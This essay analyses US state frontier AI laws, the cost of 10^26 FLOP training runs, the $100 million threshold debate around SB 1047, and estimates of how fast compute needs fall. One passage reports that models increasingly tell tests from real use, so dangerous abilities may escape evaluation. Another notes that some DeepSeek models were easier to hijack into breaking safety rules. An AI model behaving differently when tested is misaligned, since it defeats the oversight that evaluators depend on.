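# Can state law control AI models that are cheap to train? Training cost, proliferation and the choice of a legal threshold

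## What does it cost to train a model, and why do state laws ask?

The US states of California, New York and Illinois regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models through statutes that lawyers usually call frontier AI laws. These laws require developers to disclose how they handle the most severe risks and to report serious incidents. They apply only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, and the heavier duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold. Developers of smaller, cheaper models are exempt, and whether that exemption is sensible or leaves a gap in the law depends a good deal on what training costs.

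### Training, changing and copying a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets the values of these numbers. A computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the model can write software or explain a contract. Developers call this first long run pre-training. In shorter rounds afterwards, called post-training, they train the model to follow instructions, work through problems in steps or refuse certain requests.

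Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. It is usually cheap. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that it takes around 1% of the computation used in pre-training, with about 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also cite estimates that various post-training improvements can raise a model's capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that capability gains increasingly come from post-training. The 1% figure may therefore now be too low for the leading companies' own models, but it remains a fair guide to the computation an outsider uses to adapt someone else's model.

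Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer only needs to be able to query the stronger model and doesn't need access to its weights.

Most of the companies with the strongest models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the models. An open-weight model, by contrast, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing weights is effectively final because the developer cannot recall the copies.

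Whoever downloads such a model skips the training bill and pays only to run it. Training is one large expense that falls on the maker. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, costs a little every time somebody uses it, and the number of copies that can run at once depends only on the hardware available. (For a sense of scale, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, from a research group that tracks the industry, has an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time.)

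News reports on the price of AI are mostly about inference, which AI services charge for by the token, a fragment of a word. The Los Angeles Times reported in *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026) that token prices had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Falling token prices don't mean that training chips have become cheaper at the same rate. On an earnings call in November 2026, Colette Kress, the finance chief of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, but that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips*, 2026). A developer renting chips for a training run has to pay these higher rents, even as customers pay less for a model's output.

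### From operations to dollars

The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations *per second*. Nvidia's A100, an older chip that Heim and Koessler use as an example, can do 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The threshold in the state laws is 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, so reaching it in a week would take about 530,000 of these chips.

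Turning operations into money takes three more numbers:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × share of speed achieved) × rental price

No chip works at its rated speed for a whole training run, so the cost depends on the share of that speed it achieves. Chips wait for data from memory and from the thousands of other chips training the same model, and sometimes a part fails and the run has to restart from an earlier point. Suppose a chip is rated at 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022) and achieves 40% of that. Then 10^26 operations take 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips running continuously.

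Two dollars an hour was a reasonable price not long ago. One-year contracts for the H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Prices have kept rising. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median list price of $3.92 in November 2026 for an H100 without a long commitment. At that rate, the same 69 million hours would cost $272 million.

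A newer chip shortens the job. Nvidia rates a board of eight B300s at 36 × 10^15 operations a second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. That speed is for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a regular pattern, and ordinary training does not fit the pattern. The "dense" speed is half as high, or 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip. Using Nvidia's figure in the formula would therefore give half the true cost. At 40% use, 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours on B300s.

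The B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to an index by the startup Liquid Compute that appears in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The recent price falls between Sarı's median list prices of $5.02 for reserved B300s and $9.32 for on-demand ones.

| Chip and price | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Price per hour | Cost |
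|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations a second, round-number price | 69 million | $2.00 | $139 million |
| B300, index price, November 2025 | 31 million | $4.55 | $140 million |
| B300, reserved list price, November 2026 | 31 million | $5.02 | $155 million |
| B300, index price, November 2026 | 31 million | $7.19 | $222 million |
| B300, on-demand list price, November 2026 | 31 million | $9.32 | $288 million |

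So the same run on the same chip became 58% more expensive within a year. None of these prices is quite what a large developer would pay, because large developers negotiate their own contracts, which Sarı's index excludes. The on-demand price is the least realistic, because nobody could get tens of thousands of chips that way. In early November, Sarı could confirm available stock for only 10% of B300 listings.

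The other inputs affect the estimate about as much as the price does. If the chips achieve 30% of their rated speed instead of 40%, the $222 million becomes $296 million; at 50% it is $178 million. A developer can also do much of the arithmetic with shorter, 8-bit numbers, which the B300 handles twice as fast. If the chips still achieved 40%, that would cut the cost to about $111 million without changing the number of operations. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, is already running at several cloud companies. At 40% of a rated 4 × 10^15 operations a second, it would need only 17 million chip-hours, and a developer would save money by switching from the B300 at any rent below about $12.80 an hour. At present, 10^26 FLOP seems to cost somewhere between $100 million and $300 million, and the inputs vary too much to support a more precise figure.

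This is the price of one successful run, and developing a model costs much more. Epoch AI found that hardware makes up 47–67% of the development cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. (Instead of the rental formula, it charged each run a share of the chips' purchase price, a method that suits companies that own their hardware.) Failed and exploratory runs also add to the cost. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending before selling shares to the public, which let Epoch AI compare that spending with the compute used for their published models. At both, and at the third company in the comparison, the final training runs accounted for less than half of the computing budget for research and development.

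For the largest companies, however, a run of this size is no longer a great expense. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so $222 million would be about 2% of its spending that quarter. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, includes a chart in which the most expensive single run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

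### Why legislators count operations

Legislatures would like to regulate danger, but they measure the amount of computation used in training instead, mainly because of timing. Nobody knows before a training run what the model will be able to do, and some of the precautions a law might require, such as protecting the weights from theft, have to be in place by the time the run ends. Tests of the finished model come too late for that. They have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

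The number of operations, by contrast, is something a developer can work out in advance. A common approximation is six operations for every parameter and every token of training text. The developer chooses both quantities. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens will use about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or just under 10^26 FLOP, and the company knows as much before it switches on a single chip. (The rule fits models that use all their parameters on every token. For designs that use only some of them at a time, one counts the active ones.)

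Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through scaling laws, the regular relationship that researchers have observed between training compute and a model's error in predicting text. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to do more harm if someone misuses them or they behave in ways their developers did not intend. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is weaker than the one before, and describe compute as a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using tests of those models to decide which safeguards they need.

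They give two further, more practical reasons. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets. And because compute costs money, a high compute threshold spares universities and small firms without anyone having to draft an exemption for them. A dollar threshold would spare them at least as well and is easier for a legislator to picture, but as the table shows, a change in rental prices alone can move the same training run from one side of it to the other.

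Any such filter can let through models with weak safeguards. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, give the example of the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released by then, which were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested them and found them far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than comparable American models.

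California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a lighter successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which adds yearly independent audits, on July 6, 2026. All three enacted laws set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP, according to the legal news service Mondaq. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order that has since been rescinded.

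By the same cost formula, $10,000 at the November index price rents a B300 for about 1,400 hours, enough for 4.5 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/22,000 of the legal threshold. That is far too little to train anything like today's best models from scratch. But the compute needed for a given ability falls every year, and someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model or distils a closed one starts from work that another company has paid for. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape SB 1047, argued in August 2024 that a dangerous model costing $10,000 would spread regardless of the law, and that a state should therefore aim its rules at developers whose behaviour it can change. The central question is whether a US state can control AI models that are cheap to train and, if it cannot, whether a threshold that excludes them is still worth having.

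## Why did California's first frontier AI bill choose $100 million?

When Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, the bill had no dollar threshold. It covered models based on how many operations were used to train them and what they could do. Wiener added the $100 million threshold four months later to reassure small companies, which dismayed some of the bill's supporters. Calvin's argument about the $10,000 model is a defence of that threshold.

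### How the definition changed

The bill put its duties on developers of "covered models". In the final version, they would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down any copies they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers of other models would have had almost no duties, so the definition of a covered model largely determined whom the bill would regulate. That definition changed repeatedly as the bill went through twelve versions between February and September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

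The California Legislature's original bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Read literally, the year might have limited the compute test to models trained in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis attributed the wording to a drafting oversight. By April 16, the bill had been renamed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and the year had moved. The bill now covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in any year, or one trained with enough compute to match what 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024.

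The comparison with 2024 fixed a level of ability, so if better methods halved the compute needed to reach that level, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered. The bill also offered a "limited duty exemption" to spare harmless models. A developer could claim it before training if the planned model would be weaker, on every relevant benchmark, than a model already known to lack hazardous abilities.

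Ryan Greenblatt (2024), an AI safety researcher who thought the bill good overall, recommended on May 30 in *Thoughts on SB-1047* that it use 10^26 FLOP alone. He distrusted tests of ability because developers can often raise benchmark scores without making a model much more capable. A count of operations would be simpler. It would also limit the law to expensive models for longer, since the price of an operation was falling more slowly than the number of operations needed for a given ability. Greenblatt accepted the risk that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be dangerous and go uncovered.

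The amendment of June 5 replaced the ability test with a minimum cost. A covered model now had to both use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million for those operations, at average market prices for cloud computing. Salaries and failed runs did not count toward the cost. The developer would make a reasonable estimate of it, and the $100 million threshold would rise with inflation from 2026. Because the estimate used market prices, a company couldn't avoid coverage by reporting a low internal cost for its own chips.

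The $100 million figure came from the compute threshold. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer from the bill's sponsors that predates the amendment, put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at over $100 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner told clients in July 2024 that the compute and cost thresholds were about the same. Nobody seems to have derived the figure from an estimate of the training cost at which a model becomes dangerous, or of the size at which a developer starts to take notice of state law.

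Wiener added a price that merely repeated the compute threshold, mainly because founders understand prices and because a price would keep small companies out even if computing became much cheaper. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said in Transformer's *Wiener*. In his July 1 letter to the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which both opposed the bill, he listed the $100 million requirement among the changes he had made to avoid catching startups by accident (*Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, 2024).

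The promise did not satisfy everyone. In a letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition complained that the combined definition would cause confusion and set developers against their regulator. Other critics feared that the law could hurt startups indirectly. If it made a company such as Meta responsible for what others did with its open-weight models, Meta might stop releasing the models that startups build on.

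Early versions of the bill left the original developer responsible for a modified copy of its model, however much somebody else had changed it. In principle, anyone could have trained an open-weight model for ten times as long as its developer had, and the developer would still have been responsible for the result. The June 5 text shifted responsibility to the fine-tuner once the extra training used more than 25% of the original compute.

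Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in its analysis, though it doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much further training. Leaked specifications indicated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's guidance, roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour, or one token for every 65 million used to train GPT-4.

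In August Wiener added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the minimum was meant to protect open-source developers and that no agency would be able to change it. A fine-tuner became responsible only after also passing 3 × 10^25 FLOP, though people often described $10 million alone as the threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so a fine-tuner who spent $20 million would still have been exempt. The $10 million minimum would have mattered only if prices fell by two-thirds.

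| Version in 2024 | Models covered | When a fine-tuner became responsible |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", or similar performance | No stated point |
| April 16 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or the ability such a run would have given in 2024 | No stated point |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million | Above 25% of the original compute |
| June 18 (committee proposal) | The same, but a state agency could change the FLOP figure from 2027 | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
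| Final text | The same as in June | At 3 × 10^25 FLOP and above $10 million |

The California Legislature's final text appears to contain a mistake. It made the original developer responsible for "derivatives" of a covered model, but its definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheap fine-tuning, which is the usual kind. A summary that the podcast 80,000 Hours broadcast with its interview of Calvin described the rule the other way round, with the original developer responsible for anything below $10 million, which was surely the intention. Either way, the rule applied only to copies of covered models, so a person who fine-tuned an exempt open-weight model for a few thousand dollars had no duties under it, and neither did the company that had released the model.

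### Calvin's argument

Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations. He spoke to 80,000 Hours on August 19, 2024, nine days before the Assembly passed the bill. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether the thresholds were arbitrary. Set out in steps, the central part of his answer goes like this:

1. If somebody can train a very dangerous model for $10,000, the model will spread whatever California's liability law requires.
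2. A state should aim its rules where they can change what developers do.
3. State law can change what developers do when a model takes very large resources to train, as a $100 million run does.
4. Models on that scale may turn out to be dangerous.
5. Therefore the state should put its duties on developers of very expensive models and leave cheap ones out.

Calvin agreed that the bill would miss some dangerous models and called that a fair objection, but he claimed that covering the cheapest of them would achieve little. Newsom's veto message later raised a similar objection about small, specialised models.

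The weakness of this argument is that a $100 million training run costs 10,000 times as much as a $10,000 one, and many developers spend amounts in between. A company that spends $5 million on a run probably has investors, lawyers and customers in California, and the example of a $10,000 model gives no reason to think it would ignore the law. The argument supports having some minimum, but it supports $10 million about as well as $100 million.

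Elsewhere in the interview, Calvin gave other reasons for the threshold, which support different parts of the definition. His point about cheap models concerns which developers a state can influence at all. He thought California could influence large developers, wherever they were based, because they would not give up so big a market. He cited a Supreme Court decision that let the state apply its animal-welfare rules to pork from elsewhere. He also thought large developers could afford to comply. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, which would be $1 million to $9 million for the smallest covered run.

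Calvin justified the 10^26 FLOP threshold on grounds of risk. The largest models with public compute figures, such as GPT-4, had used around 10^25 FLOP, and testing had not shown them to be extremely dangerous. Nobody knew what the next generation would be able to do. (Calvin spoke of models 100 times bigger, but 10^26 is only ten times 10^25.) Wiener made the same case in his July letter, writing that the threshold excluded models that evidence had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. On this reasoning, the threshold marked the limit of the evidence in 2024 and would need to move once people had tested models of that size. The Assembly committee allowed for a change in either direction, observing that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might prove harmless or that a 10^25 model might one day cause a critical harm.

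Calvin's reason for using numbers at all was clarity. He compared the threshold to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. A limit that varied with traffic and the driver's skill might fit the danger better, but drivers would not know what it was. Similarly, if the bill had covered any model that seemed dangerous all things considered, a startup could not have known whether it was exempt, and Wiener could not have promised that it was. Clarity is a good reason to pick a number, but it doesn't favour any particular one. The dollar condition also made the bill slightly less clear, since a developer near the line would have had to estimate the average market price of computing as well as count operations.

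Rodriguez then asked about breakthroughs that would let developers build equally capable models with far less compute. Calvin expected efficiency to improve by "a single-digit multiple" each year. He conceded that the bill would not do much if efficiency suddenly improved 10,000-fold or 100,000-fold, and he doubted that any state law would. He described the bill as partly a bet that the danger would come from "very large, expensive systems".

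A 10,000-fold gain would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to $10,000. Steady progress of threefold a year would achieve the same reduction in a little over eight years. Choosing the threshold was therefore a bet that the law would be useful for several years before the models it was meant to cover became cheap to train.

### Did the amendment weaken the bill?

The best-known objection came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post of June 6, 2024, he called the addition of the $100 million threshold "The Big Flip" and wrote, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further."

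His reasoning is easier to follow if one writes the old and new definitions as the number of operations above which a model is covered:

April threshold = the smaller of 10^26 and the operations needed to match a 2024 run of 10^26

June threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ the price of one operation)

Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, and that over the next few years the price of an operation and the compute needed for a given ability both halve. The April threshold falls to 5 × 10^25 operations, because that is now enough to reach the 2024 level of ability. The June threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, because $100 million now buys twice as much compute. With the better methods, a run of that size matches a 2024 run of 4 × 10^26 operations. The April bill would still have covered models at the 2024 level of ability, while under the June bill a developer could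 go well past that level and remain exempt.

Mowshowitz expected the change to make a difference soon. He cited a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. Opponents of the bill noticed the same effect. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an interview with its partner Anjney Midha in which the interviewer asked whether the dollar amount made the compute threshold obsolete.

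In *Guide to SB 1047*, his post on the final bill, Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. But chip rents have risen, and such a run still seems to cost at least that much. Had the bill become law, the count of operations would probably still have decided which models it covered, and adding "and $100 million" would so far have made little difference. The same amendment did weaken the bill by deleting the ability test, because any fixed count of operations lets through more capable models as methods improve, with or without a cost threshold.

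The $100 million minimum would have limited what California could do about this, because from 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP threshold but not the dollar figure. Mowshowitz concluded that the agency would be able to raise the FLOP threshold but not lower it. But at the B300's index price in November 2026, $100 million buys about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, so the agency could have lowered the threshold by about half, though no further. The Assembly committee wrote that the legislature might have to change the dollar figure if 10^26 FLOP runs came to cost less than $100 million and proved dangerous.

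Mowshowitz himself thought the practical damage might be small. The largest companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a training run, so a developer who spent only that much in 2026 would be training a weaker model than others already had, and could have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway. But less than two weeks later the Assembly committee proposed abolishing that exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before they had a model to test. Greenblatt regretted the loss because it raised the cost of compliance without, as far as he could tell, improving safety. Losing the exemption also strengthened the case for a threshold in dollars. Without it, the April definition would have covered smaller and smaller developers as methods improved, with no simple way out for those whose models were harmless. By August Mowshowitz supported the final bill and called it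 the best "light-touch" bill anybody was going to get.

A commenter on his June post defended the amendment on different grounds from Calvin's. The commenter was almost certainly Greenblatt, because they mentioned having proposed a fixed 10^26 threshold in an earlier post, and Greenblatt had done that a week before. They argued that if developers can turn money into ability with reasonable efficiency, the first hazardous model will probably come from somebody who spends a great deal. By the time $100 million is enough to build one, either more expensive models will already have transformed the world, or researchers will have needed a good while to find the necessary improvements. Either way, the government would in principle have time to respond. The commenter saw two worrying but somewhat unlikely exceptions. Hazardous abilities might arrive very soon, in the next generation of models, or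 they might follow a sudden jump in efficiency.

Calvin explained why a state can do little about a very cheap dangerous model. But if Greenblatt is right, the state will get a warning first, because the danger will already have appeared in an expensive model. The warning will help only if legislators act on it, and Calvin gave reasons in the same interview to doubt that they would act quickly. He warned that a state that waits for clear evidence of danger will set up its rules too late. He also recalled that Wiener had needed at least three attempts to pass a bill that removed the need to prove, in car break-in cases, that the car door had been locked.

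### What the argument takes for granted

Calvin's case for the threshold, with Greenblatt's addition, needs the following to be true:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a modest multiple each year, without a sudden drop of 10,000-fold or more.
2. Dangerous abilities appear first in models that are very expensive to train.
3. Enough time passes before cheap models gain the same abilities for a government to respond, and governments use that time.
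4. Once a dangerous model is cheap to make, state law cannot do much to stop it from spreading.
5. Developers who can spend $100 million on a training run change their conduct in response to state law, while developers of very cheap models mostly do not.
6. A state can enforce its rules against developers based elsewhere, as long as they do business there.
7. The size or price of a training run is a good enough guide to which models might be dangerous.

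## How fast does the cost of reaching a given capability fall?

Calvin expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a single-digit factor each year. Published estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. At the sixtyfold rate, a capability that costs $100 million to reach today would cost $10,000 in a little over two years. More time than that passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the enactment of Illinois's law.

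### Where the savings come from

Better hardware lowers the price of each operation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year over the past six decades. At that pace, cutting a cost 10,000-fold through better hardware alone would take almost 23 years. Renters have seen no improvement recently, since the price of renting a B300 rose by 58% in the year to November 2026. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a set of economic scenarios, assumes gains of only 10% to 25% a year, because memory now makes up most of the cost of an AI chip.

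A fast fall in cost must therefore come from needing fewer operations. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better training data and help from stronger models account for much of it.

In early 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for roughly $43,000. Seven years later, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with nanochat, which cost $73 to train. That is a 600-fold fall, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes roughly divides the fall into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that gets more work out of the chips, and 8 from better data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on a carefully chosen collection of educational text. Byrnes describes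 the split as plausible at a glance and did not check it in detail.

To compare the effects of algorithms and data, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of published model designs and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that data mattered more, but saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more.

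Distillation reduces the cost of training further. An early example, DistilBERT, was a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's ability and took 3% of the compute, according to a 2026 essay by Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself, which had to happen first. Distillation also does little for a developer who wants to go beyond the best existing model. Compute requirements can therefore fall faster for developers reproducing a capability than for those trying to reach a new one. The rate for developers reproducing a capability, called catch-up progress, determines how soon a $100 million capability might cost $10,000.

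### Two ways to measure the fall

The most direct method is to pick a level of ability, find the first model that reached it, and then plot each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these points gives the yearly fall in compute. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher measured ability with an index that averages scores on several benchmarks, and took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates.

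The lines for different levels of ability had very different slopes. The median was a 16-fold fall each year, and Scher's judgement-weighted average was about 60-fold. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The interval is so wide partly because each line is based on only a few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. xAI had probably used much more compute than it needed, since a fivefold fall every month would amount to a fall of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year. One of Scher's own lines implied a 30,000-fold fall each year. Errors in the compute estimates also bias the results, because the method selects the model that used the least compute at each level and so tends to pick models whose estimates are too low. Reasoning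 models add another distortion because they work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

The other method is to assume a formula that links ability, compute and time, and fit it to many models at once. The most quoted figure, a threefold fall each year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The paper covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so its estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold on updated data.

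Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Then they assumed that

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Comparisons of larger and smaller models that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168 across three Llama families. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. A developer could therefore reach last year's ability with about a sixth of last year's compute.

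The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold fall each year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the whole range at 1-fold to 50-fold. They also left out distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. That is reasonable for studying progress at the frontier, but it excludes one of the cheapest ways to copy another developer's model.

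Statistical models of this kind also tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the results badly in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers found.

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Most older estimates barely count post-training, and reasoning models added roughly another factor of ten on some science and mathematics tests. But Ho is uneasy about so high a figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient, which seems like a lot for two models with fairly similar designs.

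Several other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of twofold to sixfold from a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, though mainly for the compute needed to run a model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the limit on the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. The limit kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly saving on every kind of task.

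Part of the disagreement seems to come from whose models the researchers count. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They looked for the smallest training run that reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (15%, on a scale where random guessing gets zero). The compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If those falls took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, they equal about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, close to the Rosetta Stone estimate and Scher's weighted average respectively.

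At November 2026 rents for the B300, the 50-fold fall would have cut the cost of that score from about $280,000 to $5,600. An 8,000-fold fall would have cut it to $35, which is hard to believe unless somebody else had paid for much of the training. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models as one thing that could make one developer look more efficient than another. They estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer, and Microsoft's Phi models are well known for training on text written by other models. The fastest estimates probably reflect a good deal of help from teacher models whose cost was not counted.

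### From $100 million to $10,000

A cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, or 10^4, to get from $100 million to $10,000. If it falls by the same factor every year, the number of years this takes is 4 divided by the base-10 logarithm of that yearly factor.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from $100 million to $10,000 | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 20.4 | Experiments with very small runs, 2019–2025 |
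| 3× | 8.4 | Statistical model of pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| 6× | 5.1 | Statistical model using 38 benchmarks |
| 10× | 4.0 | Best guess including post-training, 2026 |
| 16× | 3.3 | Lines on a graph, median, 2023–2025 |
| 60× (1.76 factors of ten) | 2.3 | Lines on a graph, weighted average, 2023–2025 |

The table holds the price of an operation constant. If compute per dollar also improved 1.5-fold each year, the 8.4 years at threefold annual progress would shrink to about six. If hardware rents instead kept rising by 58% a year, the 8.4 years would grow to more than 14. At 60-fold annual progress, hardware prices make little difference.

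A single-digit multiple could mean anything from 2-fold, which takes 13 years, to 9-fold, which takes just over four. Calvin's assumption therefore fits most of the estimates, and Ho's best guess is only slightly outside it. But the assumption was too loose to show how long a $100 million threshold would remain useful. If catch-up progress is really 16-fold or more, Calvin was too optimistic, and a legislature would have perhaps three years before today's most expensive models were within a hobbyist's reach. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites the full range from 3-fold to 60-fold, warns that compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

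The faster rates are also the riskiest to extrapolate. Scher's trend lines cover about two years at most, and each starts from the first model to reach a given level of capability, which may have been wasteful. Later developers can remove that waste only once, and then they need new methods, better data or a better teacher model to keep cutting the cost at the same pace.

### Small runs may gain less

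Most estimates assume that a better technique saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the proportion saved by the most important techniques varies with scale. They removed improvements of the past decade from a small language model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

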